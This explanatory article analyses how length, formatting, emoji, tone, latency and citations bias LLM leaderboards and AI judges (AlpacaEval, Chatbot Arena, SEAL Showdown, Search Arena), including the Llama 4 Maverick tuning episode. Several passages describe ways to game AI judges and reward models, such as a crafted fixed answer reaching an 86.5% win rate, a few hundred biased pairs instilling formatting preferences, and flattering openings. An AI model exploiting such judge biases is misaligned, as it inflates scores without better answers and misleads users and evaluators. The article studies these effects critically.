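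The rise in correlation makes sense if the AI judge gave length much more weight than the voters did. Removing length altogether puts the judge's weight below the voters', but agreement still improves if zero is closer to their weight than the judge's original weight was. That is roughly the case if the judge weighted length more than twice as heavily as the voters. So the 0.98 correlation is decent evidence that GPT-4 Turbo overvalued length by the standards of Arena's voters, but it can't show that the right weight is zero.

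In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) make a more relevant comparison. They reproduced the original test, then used a later Arena ranking, both as published and corrected for length.

| Arena ranking | Correlation with raw AlpacaEval | Correlation with length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 0.927 | 0.975 |
| August 2024 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| August 2024, corrected for length | 0.917 | 0.969 |

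The benefit nearly disappears with the ordinary August ranking, which included more models, but is large with the length-corrected one. One would expect this if both corrections remove the influence of length. But the two rankings could also agree because both corrections remove too much, since each subtracts whatever goes along with length, including useful content.

The test could also be gamed, despite its high correlation with Arena. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which a single fixed, uninformative answer, crafted to fool the judge, reached a corrected win rate of 86.5%.

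### Length as a mediator

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, so in their view the raw win rate combines a model's effect through the length of its answers with its effect through everything else about them. The correction tries to isolate the second effect, which statisticians call the controlled direct effect: the effect of changing the model while holding length fixed.

Estimating that effect from observed answers requires that nothing unmeasured influences both the choice of model and the judge's preference, and that nothing unmeasured influences both the length of an answer and the judge's preference. AlpacaEval easily meets the first condition, since every model answers the same 805 instructions. It is less likely to meet the second, because how much relevant information a model can provide on a question affects both the length of its answer and the judge's preference.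 The difficulty term captures how hard the question is for the baseline, but not how much relevant information the tested model can provide.

Suppose the baseline spends 50 words on each useful point and the tested model spends 100. On average each makes four points, the baseline in 200 words and the tested model in 400, so a reader who cared only about the points would have no preference. But on questions where both wrote 300 words, the baseline made six points and the tested model three, so the baseline wins. Comparing them at equal length selects questions on which the baseline had more to say than usual and the tested model had less.

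One can defend that result by arguing that readers' time is valuable and the baseline tells them more per minute of reading. But the corrected score is then closer to a measure of information per word than of an answer's overall usefulness.

The size of the error depends on how much of length's apparent effect comes from content. Suppose two models are otherwise equal, but one typically writes answers that are one standard deviation longer. Suppose also that this extra length adds 0.25 to the log-odds of winning, close to the 0.249 that LMSYS estimated from Arena's votes. If 0.15 of this comes from useful content in the longer answers, only the remaining 0.10 is a preference for length itself.

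| Treatment of length | Longer-winded model's advantage (log-odds) | Its chance of winning | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.25 | 56% | 17 too high |
| Remove only the 0.10 | 0.15 | 54% | 0 |
| Remove all 0.25 | 0 | 50% | 26 too low |

The full correction underrates the model with longer answers by 0.15 × 174, or about 26 Elo points, which is a larger error than making no correction would have left. In general, subtracting the whole length effect improves the estimate only if content accounts for less than half of that effect, and the regression can't show whether it does.

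In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges scored 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness, conciseness and correctness, and three trained people scored each answer on the same qualities. The AI judges gave higher scores to longer answers, but this association effectively disappeared when the regression included the human scores. The AI judges therefore liked longer answers about as much as the human scores would predict.

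If that held generally, removing the whole association with length would be a serious over-correction. But as Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge in their assumptions, people may share the judges' preference for longer answers, in which case the human scores reflect that bias as well as quality. These scores were also for single answers, and length may impress a judge more when a longer answer is compared with a shorter one.

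Dubois and colleagues produced an extreme case of the same problem when they tried to game their own method. They took GPT-4's answers and cut most of them to a few characters, leaving intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. The cutting made answers both short and bad, so a regression without a penalty attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A mild penalty on large length coefficients lowered the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The penalty made almost no difference to ordinary models, so it also does little about the ordinary version of the problem, in which a model writes less when it knows less.

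"Equal length" is ambiguous in practice, because a developer can shorten an answer by deleting repetition or by deleting facts, and a judge would react differently to each. The regression gives one number for both. Dubois and colleagues list the wish to compare answers at equal length as a simplifying assumption, and it is a large one because deciding how much to write is part of answering well.

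### Desirability, information mass and matched lengths

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, give a different account of why longer answers win. They treat an answer's quality as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency, lack of toxic language and similar qualities, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it grows with length. They measure it with conditional entropy, which is meant to capture how much an answer contains beyond what the instruction supplied. On this account, judges reward length because longer answers usually contain more information.

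To test the first part, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions in ways that changed desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Illogical, biased, toxic and self-contradictory answers lost heavily to GPT-4's normal ones, as did answers padded with broad, unrelated details. Pasting the same answer three times in a row lowered its win rate to below 50%, so GPT-4 Turbo's preference for long answers was not due to the number of words itself.

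For the second part, they asked for concise or detailed answers without asking for better ones. Detailed answers beat normal ones, which beat concise ones. This fits the theory, but asking for detail can change an answer's structure and tone as well as its information, so the result is weaker evidence than the pasted copies. A prompt that combined both ideas by asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's raw win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 70.2%.

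Instead of using the regression, Hu and colleagues compare answers of similar length. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each instruction, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. The test compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band. They also recruited 25 people from the technology industry to judge the same pairs. The table gives win rates for answers from three models under three prompts, where "enhanced" is the combined prompt.

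| Answers | People, usual baseline | AI judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | AI judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4, enhanced | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
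| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 46.6 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 44.0 |

Hu and colleagues compare the first two columns of figures, find gaps of up to 24 points, and conclude that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable. This is not a fair test, because the people in the first column were choosing between answers of different lengths, and the length-controlled win rate is not meant to predict those choices.

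The third column is a better comparison because it shows how people judged answers of similar length. The correction still rates every set of concise answers 6 to 22 points too high and every set of enhanced answers 3 to 10 points too low, a pattern that over-correction would produce. For example, GPT-4's enhanced answers look no better than its normal ones after the correction, yet people preferred the enhanced answers 59% of the time over references of similar length.

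However, this evidence has weaknesses. A 200-word band is wide enough to leave large differences in length. The references in the shortest band averaged 146 words, so a 40-word answer would still be compared with a reference more than three times as long, which may be why the concise answers did so badly. The matched references also differ from the usual baseline answers in more than length. A model told to write at least 800 words may pad, and Hu and colleagues admit that fitting an answer to a length can change its quality.

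Another of their experiments shows that the regression works poorly on very long answers. They scored the reference answers against GPT-4's normal answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

For answers of 146 to 708 words, the correction works as intended, reducing the range of scores from 50 points to about 10. At 913 words, the corrected score drops by 18 points while the raw score drops by only 4, probably because almost none of these answers was close to the baseline's length. The regression therefore extrapolates to equal length from comparisons with large length differences. Past two standard deviations the tanh is nearly flat, so those comparisons contain hardly any information about the slope.

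Matching avoids this guesswork, but it measures the same thing. In one of Hu and colleagues' own examples, which asks whether a tweet is offensive, the tested model answered in well over 500 words and the usual baseline in far fewer. People preferred the short answer and GPT-4 the long one. When the opponent was a long reference answer instead, people and GPT-4 agreed. But people had presumably disliked the tested answer because it used 500 words to answer a simple question, and that fault no longer puts it at a disadvantage against an equally long-winded reference.

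Matching lengths is more useful for estimating how much of an improvement came with extra words. Hu and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, in the Tülu 2 models. DPO raised the raw win rate by 8.3 points for the largest model and 4.7 for the smallest, while their answers grew by roughly 80 words. When the reference answers were matched for length, the gains were 7.0 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained, with a larger share remaining for the largest model.

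### Removing length from a reward model

Correcting a leaderboard does nothing to stop a chatbot from learning to ramble during training. Huang, Qiu and colleagues applied a similar idea to reward models. Their method starts with a large set of answers that the reward model has already scored. For each answer, it estimates the average score of answers of about the same length and subtracts it. For two answers of lengths L₁ and L₂ with scores r₁ and r₂, the corrected difference is

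(r₁ − r₂) − (m(L₁) − m(L₂))

where m(L) is the average score near length L, which they estimate with a smooth local regression. If 300-word answers score 2.0 on average and 100-word answers 1.2, then a 300-word answer must lead a 100-word one by more than 0.8 to come out ahead. The calculation needs no new training and takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on one processor.

The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. This is the toy case with the content share assumed to be zero. Huang, Qiu and colleagues recognise that the assumption can fail and offer a setting that subtracts only part of the estimated effect, though someone would still have to decide how much to subtract.

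The results are nonetheless good, and some come from tests that do not depend on Arena. On RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the method raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models, and no model lost more than about one point. Subtracting a flat penalty for every character raised accuracy by 2.2 points on average. So for these reward models and pairs, removing the whole association with length was better than leaving it in.

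They then used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. With one reward model, Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 51.4%, compared with 41.8% when the original scores chose the pairs, and its answers averaged 1,867 characters instead of 2,404. Part of that gain is circular, since the training and the test both discount length. The model's average on eight other benchmarks, which is more informative, was 61.9 with the corrected scores and 60.5 with the original ones, but it had scored 62.7 before either kind of training.

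### Who still uses AlpacaEval

The AlpacaEval leaderboard is no longer updated. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the last official table dates from 27 December 2024 and includes none of the leading models of 2026. The developers warn on PyPI's *alpaca eval* page that the benchmark's instructions may not represent advanced use and that AI judges may favour style over factual accuracy.

Researchers still use length-controlled AlpacaEval to compare training methods on small open models. In October 2026, *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reported raw and length-controlled win rates from the original GPT-4 Turbo judge. Other researchers give models the same instructions but change how the answers are judged. *Accelerating LLM Inference via Vector Index Based Output Embeddings* (2026) used GPT-5 Nano as the judge to check whether a faster way of generating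 text had made the answers worse. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) dropped the length correction and instead told the judge not to prefer an answer merely for being longer.

The correction is also used in other tests. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applied it to translations, where it changed win rates by only a point or two, presumably because a translation's length depends largely on the original text. Arena-Hard-v2, another test with an AI judge, has a built-in length correction, which *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used to check its own results.

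The correlation of 0.98 does not carry over to these variants because, as Tsai and colleagues point out, it applies to the original judge and baseline, and they changed both. One of their results should worry anyone who relies on the length correction. After three rounds of training, a Mistral model's average answer had grown from 1,375 characters to 7,506, yet its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o (18.4%) was almost the same as its raw win rate (18.5%). The judge may have given no credit for the extra text, or, as with GPT-4's 913-word answers, too few answers may have been near the baseline's length for the regression to detect any credit it gave.

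## Llama 4 Maverick: a model tuned for voters, and the correction for emoji and tone

Style control and length-controlled AlpacaEval correct for a few features that analysts chose in advance, and developers can win votes in ways that neither covers. In April 2025, Meta took second place on Chatbot Arena with an unreleased version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned to appeal to people. The version it released came 32nd.

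### Two versions of one model

Meta released Maverick on 5 April as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena and attributed it to an "experimental chat version". The leaderboard listed this version as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, in second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the label was accurate, but that Meta didn't mention the score belonged to a different model from the one people could download.

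Users soon noticed that the released version differed from the one on the leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the released version was more concise and lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. A comment in the newsletter thezvi complained that it was hard to find an answer from it that didn't open by praising the user's question.

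The Decoder reported that style control moved the experimental version from second place to fifth. The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April, without style control. If the two versions had differed only in length and formatting, style control should have ranked them about level, which would have required the released version to climb about 27 places. That seems unlikely, given that Claude 3 Opus rose only six places overall in LMSYS's 2024 results. The tuning probably also changed things that style control didn't measure, such as tone, and it may have made some answers more helpful. As in 2024, though, ranks exaggerate the gap between the two versions.

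### What the Arena published and changed

LMArena responded on 8 April that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the released version to the leaderboard and said it would update its policies.

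Meta said that it routinely experiments with different versions and had optimised this one for chat. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was more candid in a podcast interview later that month (Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg*). He said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. He also said that optimising too much for tests like Arena had led Meta astray, because it hadn't produced the most usage or the best feedback in Meta's own app. Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to play down the leaderboard, since the released model ranked 35th on it by then. But Meta could compare Arena's votes with what people did in its own app, which few outsiders can do.

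The rules at the time were ambiguous. Since March 2024, the LMSYS (2024) policy had limited the public leaderboard to models that third parties could use, whether as downloads, through a programming interface or as a service. An unreleased version doesn't obviously qualify, but heise online noted that no rule expressly forbade customised models. Arena's policy, updated on 30 April 2026, is much clearer. A developer that tests a model before release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it intends to release, and must make it public within two weeks of the score. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again. This stops developers from ranking one model and releasing another, but they can still tune the released model for votes.

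The experimental version was also one of many that Meta tested on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants tested before Llama 4 came out, and argued that picking the best of many variants inflates the score.

Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrived. It argued that any larger gain has to come from substantial improvements to the model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

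Arena's answer is that new votes will correct for the luck that probably helped the best-scoring of 50 variants. But if a variant scored well because voters enjoy emoji or compliments, its score will stay high, because new voters will enjoy them too. By Arena's argument, that is a real improvement, but style control exists because some of what voters like may have little to do with the quality of an answer.

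### Adding emoji and tone to the regression

The same month, LMArena published an extension of style control that it called sentiment control. It added the number of emoji in each answer and a grade for the answer's tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the grades. It read the whole conversation and chose one of five levels for the chatbot's side of it:

- Very positive: extremely enthusiastic, excited or cheerful.
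- Positive: friendly and supportive.
- Neutral: calm and factual, with minimal emotion.
- Negative: slightly dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated.
- Very negative: strongly dismissive, angry or sarcastic.

Gemini's instructions were to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful or gloomy the subject was, so a friendly answer about a funeral should still count as positive.

The logistic regression then gave each tone level its own coefficient, alongside those for emoji and the four original features. The natural way to code a level is as 1 if only the left-hand answer has it, −1 if only the right-hand answer does, and 0 otherwise. Because every answer has exactly one level, the five numbers for a battle always add up to zero. The regression can therefore estimate how the levels compare with one another, but not whether any of them helps or hurts in absolute terms.

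LMArena fitted the regression with all the features, then with only emoji and tone.

| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
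| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Length is still by far the strongest predictor. The coefficient for a very positive tone is about an eighth of the coefficient for length. It shrinks by about a third when the regression includes length and formatting, which suggests that enthusiastic answers tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

The emoji coefficient is slightly negative, so this part of the correction would very slightly raise the score of a model that used a lot of emoji. That is the opposite of what we would expect if emoji explained Maverick's success. But the regression holds tone constant, and Gemini may have graded some answers as very positive because of their emoji. LMArena's example of a very positive answer, about an actor's dog, has several emoji in its opening lines. A regression with emoji and without tone would help show whether emoji won votes, but LMArena didn't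 report one.

Tone looks much more important in the raw win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to 0.56 in log-odds. If the regression used standardised features, as the original style control did, and a standard deviation was half a label, the coefficients would give very positive answers an advantage of only about 0.11 over neutral ones, or a 53% chance of winning. Most of the raw advantage would therefore come from length, formatting and the strength of the models that write cheerfully.

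Voters did not always prefer the friendlier answer. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena's explanation is that people sometimes ask a chatbot to insult them and prefer one that does it well.

With all the features included, xAI's Grok 3 and the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. The original features caused some of these shifts. On the leaderboard Willison reproduced on 17 April, ordinary style control alone had already moved Grok 3 from joint second to fourth.

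LMArena cautioned that the analysis was observational and that answers with a positive tone might also be better answers. Its sample answers show how this could happen. Its example of a negative tone answers a riddle in which Sally has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The chatbot complains about the wording, then says that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. The neutral example was supposed to be a ten-word sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last, but it has nine words and breaks the pattern almost immediately. Voters would reject both answers for being wrong, and the regression could attribute those losses to tone. Correcting for tone would then lower the scores of models whose answers were friendly and correct.

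### Emoji, links and bold type in controlled pairs

Removing a feature from an answer and leaving the rest unchanged avoids much of this problem. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) looked for the same preferences in existing data, then used this method with AI judges. The table shows the percentage of preferred and rejected answers that contained each feature, in about 50,000 Arena votes and in 170,000 AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4.

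| Feature | People: preferred | People: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7.61 | 4.54 | 42.76 | 16.78 |
| Lists | 38.84 | 31.67 | 61.73 | 49.96 |
| Links | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| Emoji | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.99 | 1.40 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both prefer bold and lists, GPT-4 more strongly, and that people don't share GPT-4's preference for links and emoji. The last claim is too strong, because people also leaned towards links and emoji, though less than GPT-4 did. So few answers contained emoji that these votes are weak evidence about a model that uses them constantly. GPT-4's apparent preference for bold may also be partly an artefact, because half of the answers come from AlpacaEval's baseline model. If that model used a lot of bold and usually won on content, the same gap would appear even if bold had no effect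 on GPT-4's choices.

The controlled test deals with that objection. Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a feature, removed it, and had GPT-4 Turbo and six open preference models, most of them reward models, choose between the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each feature. A judge unaffected by the feature would choose the original about 50% of the time, with ties counting as half.

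| Judge | Bold | Lists | Links | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 87.3 | 86.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 75.0 | 97.3 |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 70.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 27.0 | 55.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 64.5 | 15.0 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 28.0 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50.0 | 58.0 | 26.5 |

Nearly all the judges favoured bold, but they differed on emoji. Skywork-Critic chose the version with emoji 97% of the time and FsfairX only 15%, so a correction estimated for one judge could make another judge's ranking worse.

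A high percentage here shows that a preference is consistent, but is little evidence that it is strong. When two answers are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for bold will decide almost every comparison. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which bold type led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content, but they give only examples, not a rate. Removing a link can also remove a useful source. No people judged these pairs, so the evidence about human taste is still only observational.

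### A few hundred examples are enough

Zhang and colleagues next measured how much biased data it takes to give a reward model such a preference. They removed every answer containing the feature from a set of training pairs, then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the feature and the rejected one was the same text without it.

| Share of biased pairs added | Chooses bold | Chooses lists |
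|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The unfiltered set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. These examples were unusually clear because each pair differed in only one respect. Ordinary preference data is messier, so it would probably take more examples to have the same effect.

Chatbots trained with these reward models also used more bold and lists. A version of Llama 3 8B that already used plenty of both used even more after DPO training, including when its reward model had seen no biased pairs. The effect was stronger in online training, where the reward model keeps scoring new answers from the chatbot, because formatting is easier to change than answer quality.

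Deleting the data that caused the problem removed 57% of the training pairs and made the resulting reward model worse at recognising good answers. A better method had the reward model produce two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of bold or the number of lists. The model's preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

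Zhang and colleagues then used an ordinary and a corrected reward model to rank eight chatbots on AlpacaEval's instructions.

| Chatbot | Ordinary reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 2 |
| OpenPipe's GPT-4 Turbo mixture | 7 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B, preference-tuned (WPO) | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 8 | 7 |
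| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 8 |

After the correction, all four Llama models fell and all four closed ones rose. The corrected order is more plausible because it no longer puts the small Llama 3 8B above GPT-4 Turbo. But both reward models were built on Llama, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is why the preference-tuned Llama still beat GPT-4 Turbo.

### Features left off the list

A judge's preference for features that a correction leaves out can still change, as the OffsetBias row in the table of judges shows. The developers of OffsetBias retrained FsfairX on data meant to remove several known biases, but not formatting bias. The preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

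Arena's regression likewise counts any constant trait that is not on the list toward a model's score. Suppose a chatbot opens every reply by complimenting the question, and this adds 0.1 to its log-odds of winning because voters like it. Its style-controlled score would be 17 points too high, enough to reorder the top ten. The developer can end up with whichever unlisted traits voters like, without knowing what those traits are, by testing several variants and keeping the one with the highest corrected score.

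Arena can add traits to its list after the fact, as it did with emoji and tone, but someone first has to guess which trait mattered, and an obvious guess such as flattery may be wrong. Liu found no detectable effect of flattery in Arena's later votes, so Maverick's compliments may not have helped it.

Many other features could also be added to the correction. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used Arena's votes to estimate how tastes vary, and found that people differ mainly over style, including readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. Neither of LMArena's lists includes readability. Adding it would stop developers from gaining votes with simpler prose, but it would also take credit away from models that explain things clearly. Because tastes differ, no single coefficient would suit every voter.

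## SEAL Showdown and Search Arena: the same correction with other voters and other questions

Chatbot Arena's style control applies one length coefficient to every vote. That works well if the taste for long, formatted answers is similar across voters and questions. Two projects from 2025 help check whether it is. SEAL Showdown collected similar comparisons from a different group of people, and Search Arena had Chatbot Arena's visitors compare models that can search the web.

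### Battles in the middle of a conversation

Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers, opened SEAL Showdown in September 2025. According to *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025), the voters are contributors to Outlier, Scale's data-labelling platform, who use a chat app called Playground for their own everyday tasks. They aren't paid to vote, but Gu told Bloomberg that they see free access to expensive models as a perk (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

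Most votes on Chatbot Arena follow a single exchange, whereas Showdown collects votes during an ongoing conversation. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the app occasionally shows a user two answers to their latest message, one from the model they have been using and one from another model. Users can decline the comparison before they see either answer. The app reveals the models' names after the vote, and the conversation continues from the winning answer.

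Nearly 89% of these users have a college degree, and their median age is 31. About a third live in Asia and a quarter in North America. Around 60% took part in three battles or fewer, and only 12.4% of their prompts were about coding.

Scale adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry regression, as Arena does, but it uses the raw difference in token count, a single count of all Markdown elements, and the difference in how long the two answers took to load. A separate term accounts for any advantage of the model already in the conversation. Arena added a similar term in May 2026.

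All three style effects were positive, so voters tended to choose the longer, more formatted and slower answer. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their opponent won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Ties presumably make up the rest. These are raw win rates, so they also reflect which models wrote at length. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first before any correction. Scale doesn't publish the coefficients or the votes, so outsiders can compare the direction of these effects with Arena's but not their size.

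The table shows how six of the 13 models ranked under each version of the correction.

| Model | No correction | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
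| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

For all 13 models, the rank after the full correction is within two places of the rank after correcting for length alone. Length therefore seems to account for most of the correction's effect here, as it did in Arena's votes.

OpenAI's o3 rose four places after the Markdown correction. Scale noticed that o3 often returned plain text through its API, and chose not to ask it for Markdown. Correcting for formatting seems easier to defend here than in most cases, because a one-line instruction might have made o3 use Markdown.

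The correction made a bigger difference once the leaderboard had grown. In November 2025, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* post on GPT-5 ranked 22 models and variants with and without style control. With style control, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from a tie for first to 12th and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 8th to 17th, while o3 rose from 17th to 11th.

### Why slower answers won

Scale hypothesizes that voters favor slower answers because they unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, though it accepts that something unmeasured could explain the pattern. One possibility is the difficulty of the question. A model that reasons before answering may spend longer on a hard question and answer it better as a result. The regression would then attribute the win to the wait when it was due to the reasoning. Scale did find that the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on harder prompts.

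The GPT-5 results don't fit the hypothesis well. Scale tested GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and higher effort normally means a longer wait. Without style control, the three versions ranked 18th, 18th and 20th, so any benefit from the wait was too small to outweigh whatever voters disliked. With style control, they ranked 14th, 19th and 21st. Scale presents this as evidence that users like GPT-5 less the more it thinks, but the correction penalises slow answers, so it may have produced part of the gap between the versions.

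Loading time also shows how far a "style" correction can drift from what a reader would want. Most people would consider slowness a drawback, but because slow answers won more often, the correction treats it as an unfair advantage and lowers slow models' scores.

Scale's safeguards against gaming may do little to protect the leaderboard from developers who tune for style. Scale promises never to give outsiders the votes behind the rankings, and to hold back data from similar users and prompts until it is at least 60 days old. Scale can then sell that data to the companies it ranks. The delay makes it harder to train on current prompts, but a general preference for long answers probably lasts much longer.

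### Questions that need a web search

Search Arena, which opened on 18 March 2025 as a tab on Chatbot Arena, collected different questions. Over seven weeks it gathered about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Search Arena* that only 19.3% of the prompts asked for a simple fact. The rest asked for other kinds of help, such as analysis, recommendations and summaries of several sources. Three experts judged 100 of the battles and, excluding ties, agreed with the users' choices 68% of the time.

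Miroyan and colleagues followed Arena's method of adding normalised differences to the regression. Their length coefficient was 0.334, or about 58 points. LMSYS had found a coefficient of 0.267, or 46 points, in ordinary chat votes when it corrected for length alone.

For simple factual questions the coefficient was only 0.156, or 27 points. Four paragraphs may well help someone comparing laptops but are of little use to someone asking when a museum closes. If voters just liked the look of a long answer, the type of question should matter less than it does. The difference suggests that voters prefer longer answers at least partly for their content.

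Answers with more citations also won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209, or about 36 points. The effect was largest for requests for analysis and was not statistically significant for guidance, such as help with debugging. Miroyan and colleagues seem to have estimated this coefficient without controlling for length, so length may explain part of it, since longer answers can make more claims and include more links to support them.

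The kind of source mattered less. Links to technical sites such as Stack Overflow, to blogs and forums, and to social media were each associated with a small advantage of 10 to 13 points, and links to Wikipedia with a disadvantage of 12. Miroyan and colleagues looked at losing answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest that its articles are often too broad for the question or too old for news. In one example about sports news, the winning answer cited a news outlet's sports pages, which had more recent information. Voters may therefore have been reacting to out-of-date information rather than to Wikipedia itself.

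The site did randomise one feature, the format of citations. Companies format them differently, which could give away a model's identity, so the site randomly showed either the company's own format or a standard one. The format made no significant difference to the votes. This test is better evidence than any of the coefficients, but it only covers how the citations looked, not how many there were.

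### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation adds substance to an answer if the linked page supports the claim, because the reader can then check it. Otherwise the citation is only presentation that makes the answer look well researched. Miroyan and colleagues tried to find out whether voters could distinguish the two.

They sampled about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request and downloaded more than 20,000 of the cited pages, using transcripts for YouTube videos. They left out samples whose pages they could not retrieve. Gemini 2.5 Flash then split each answer into claims paired with their links, read each linked page and labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the output. The researchers counted the pairs with each label in each answer and added the counts to the regression.

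Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway users, which is plausible because checking a link takes far more effort than noticing it.

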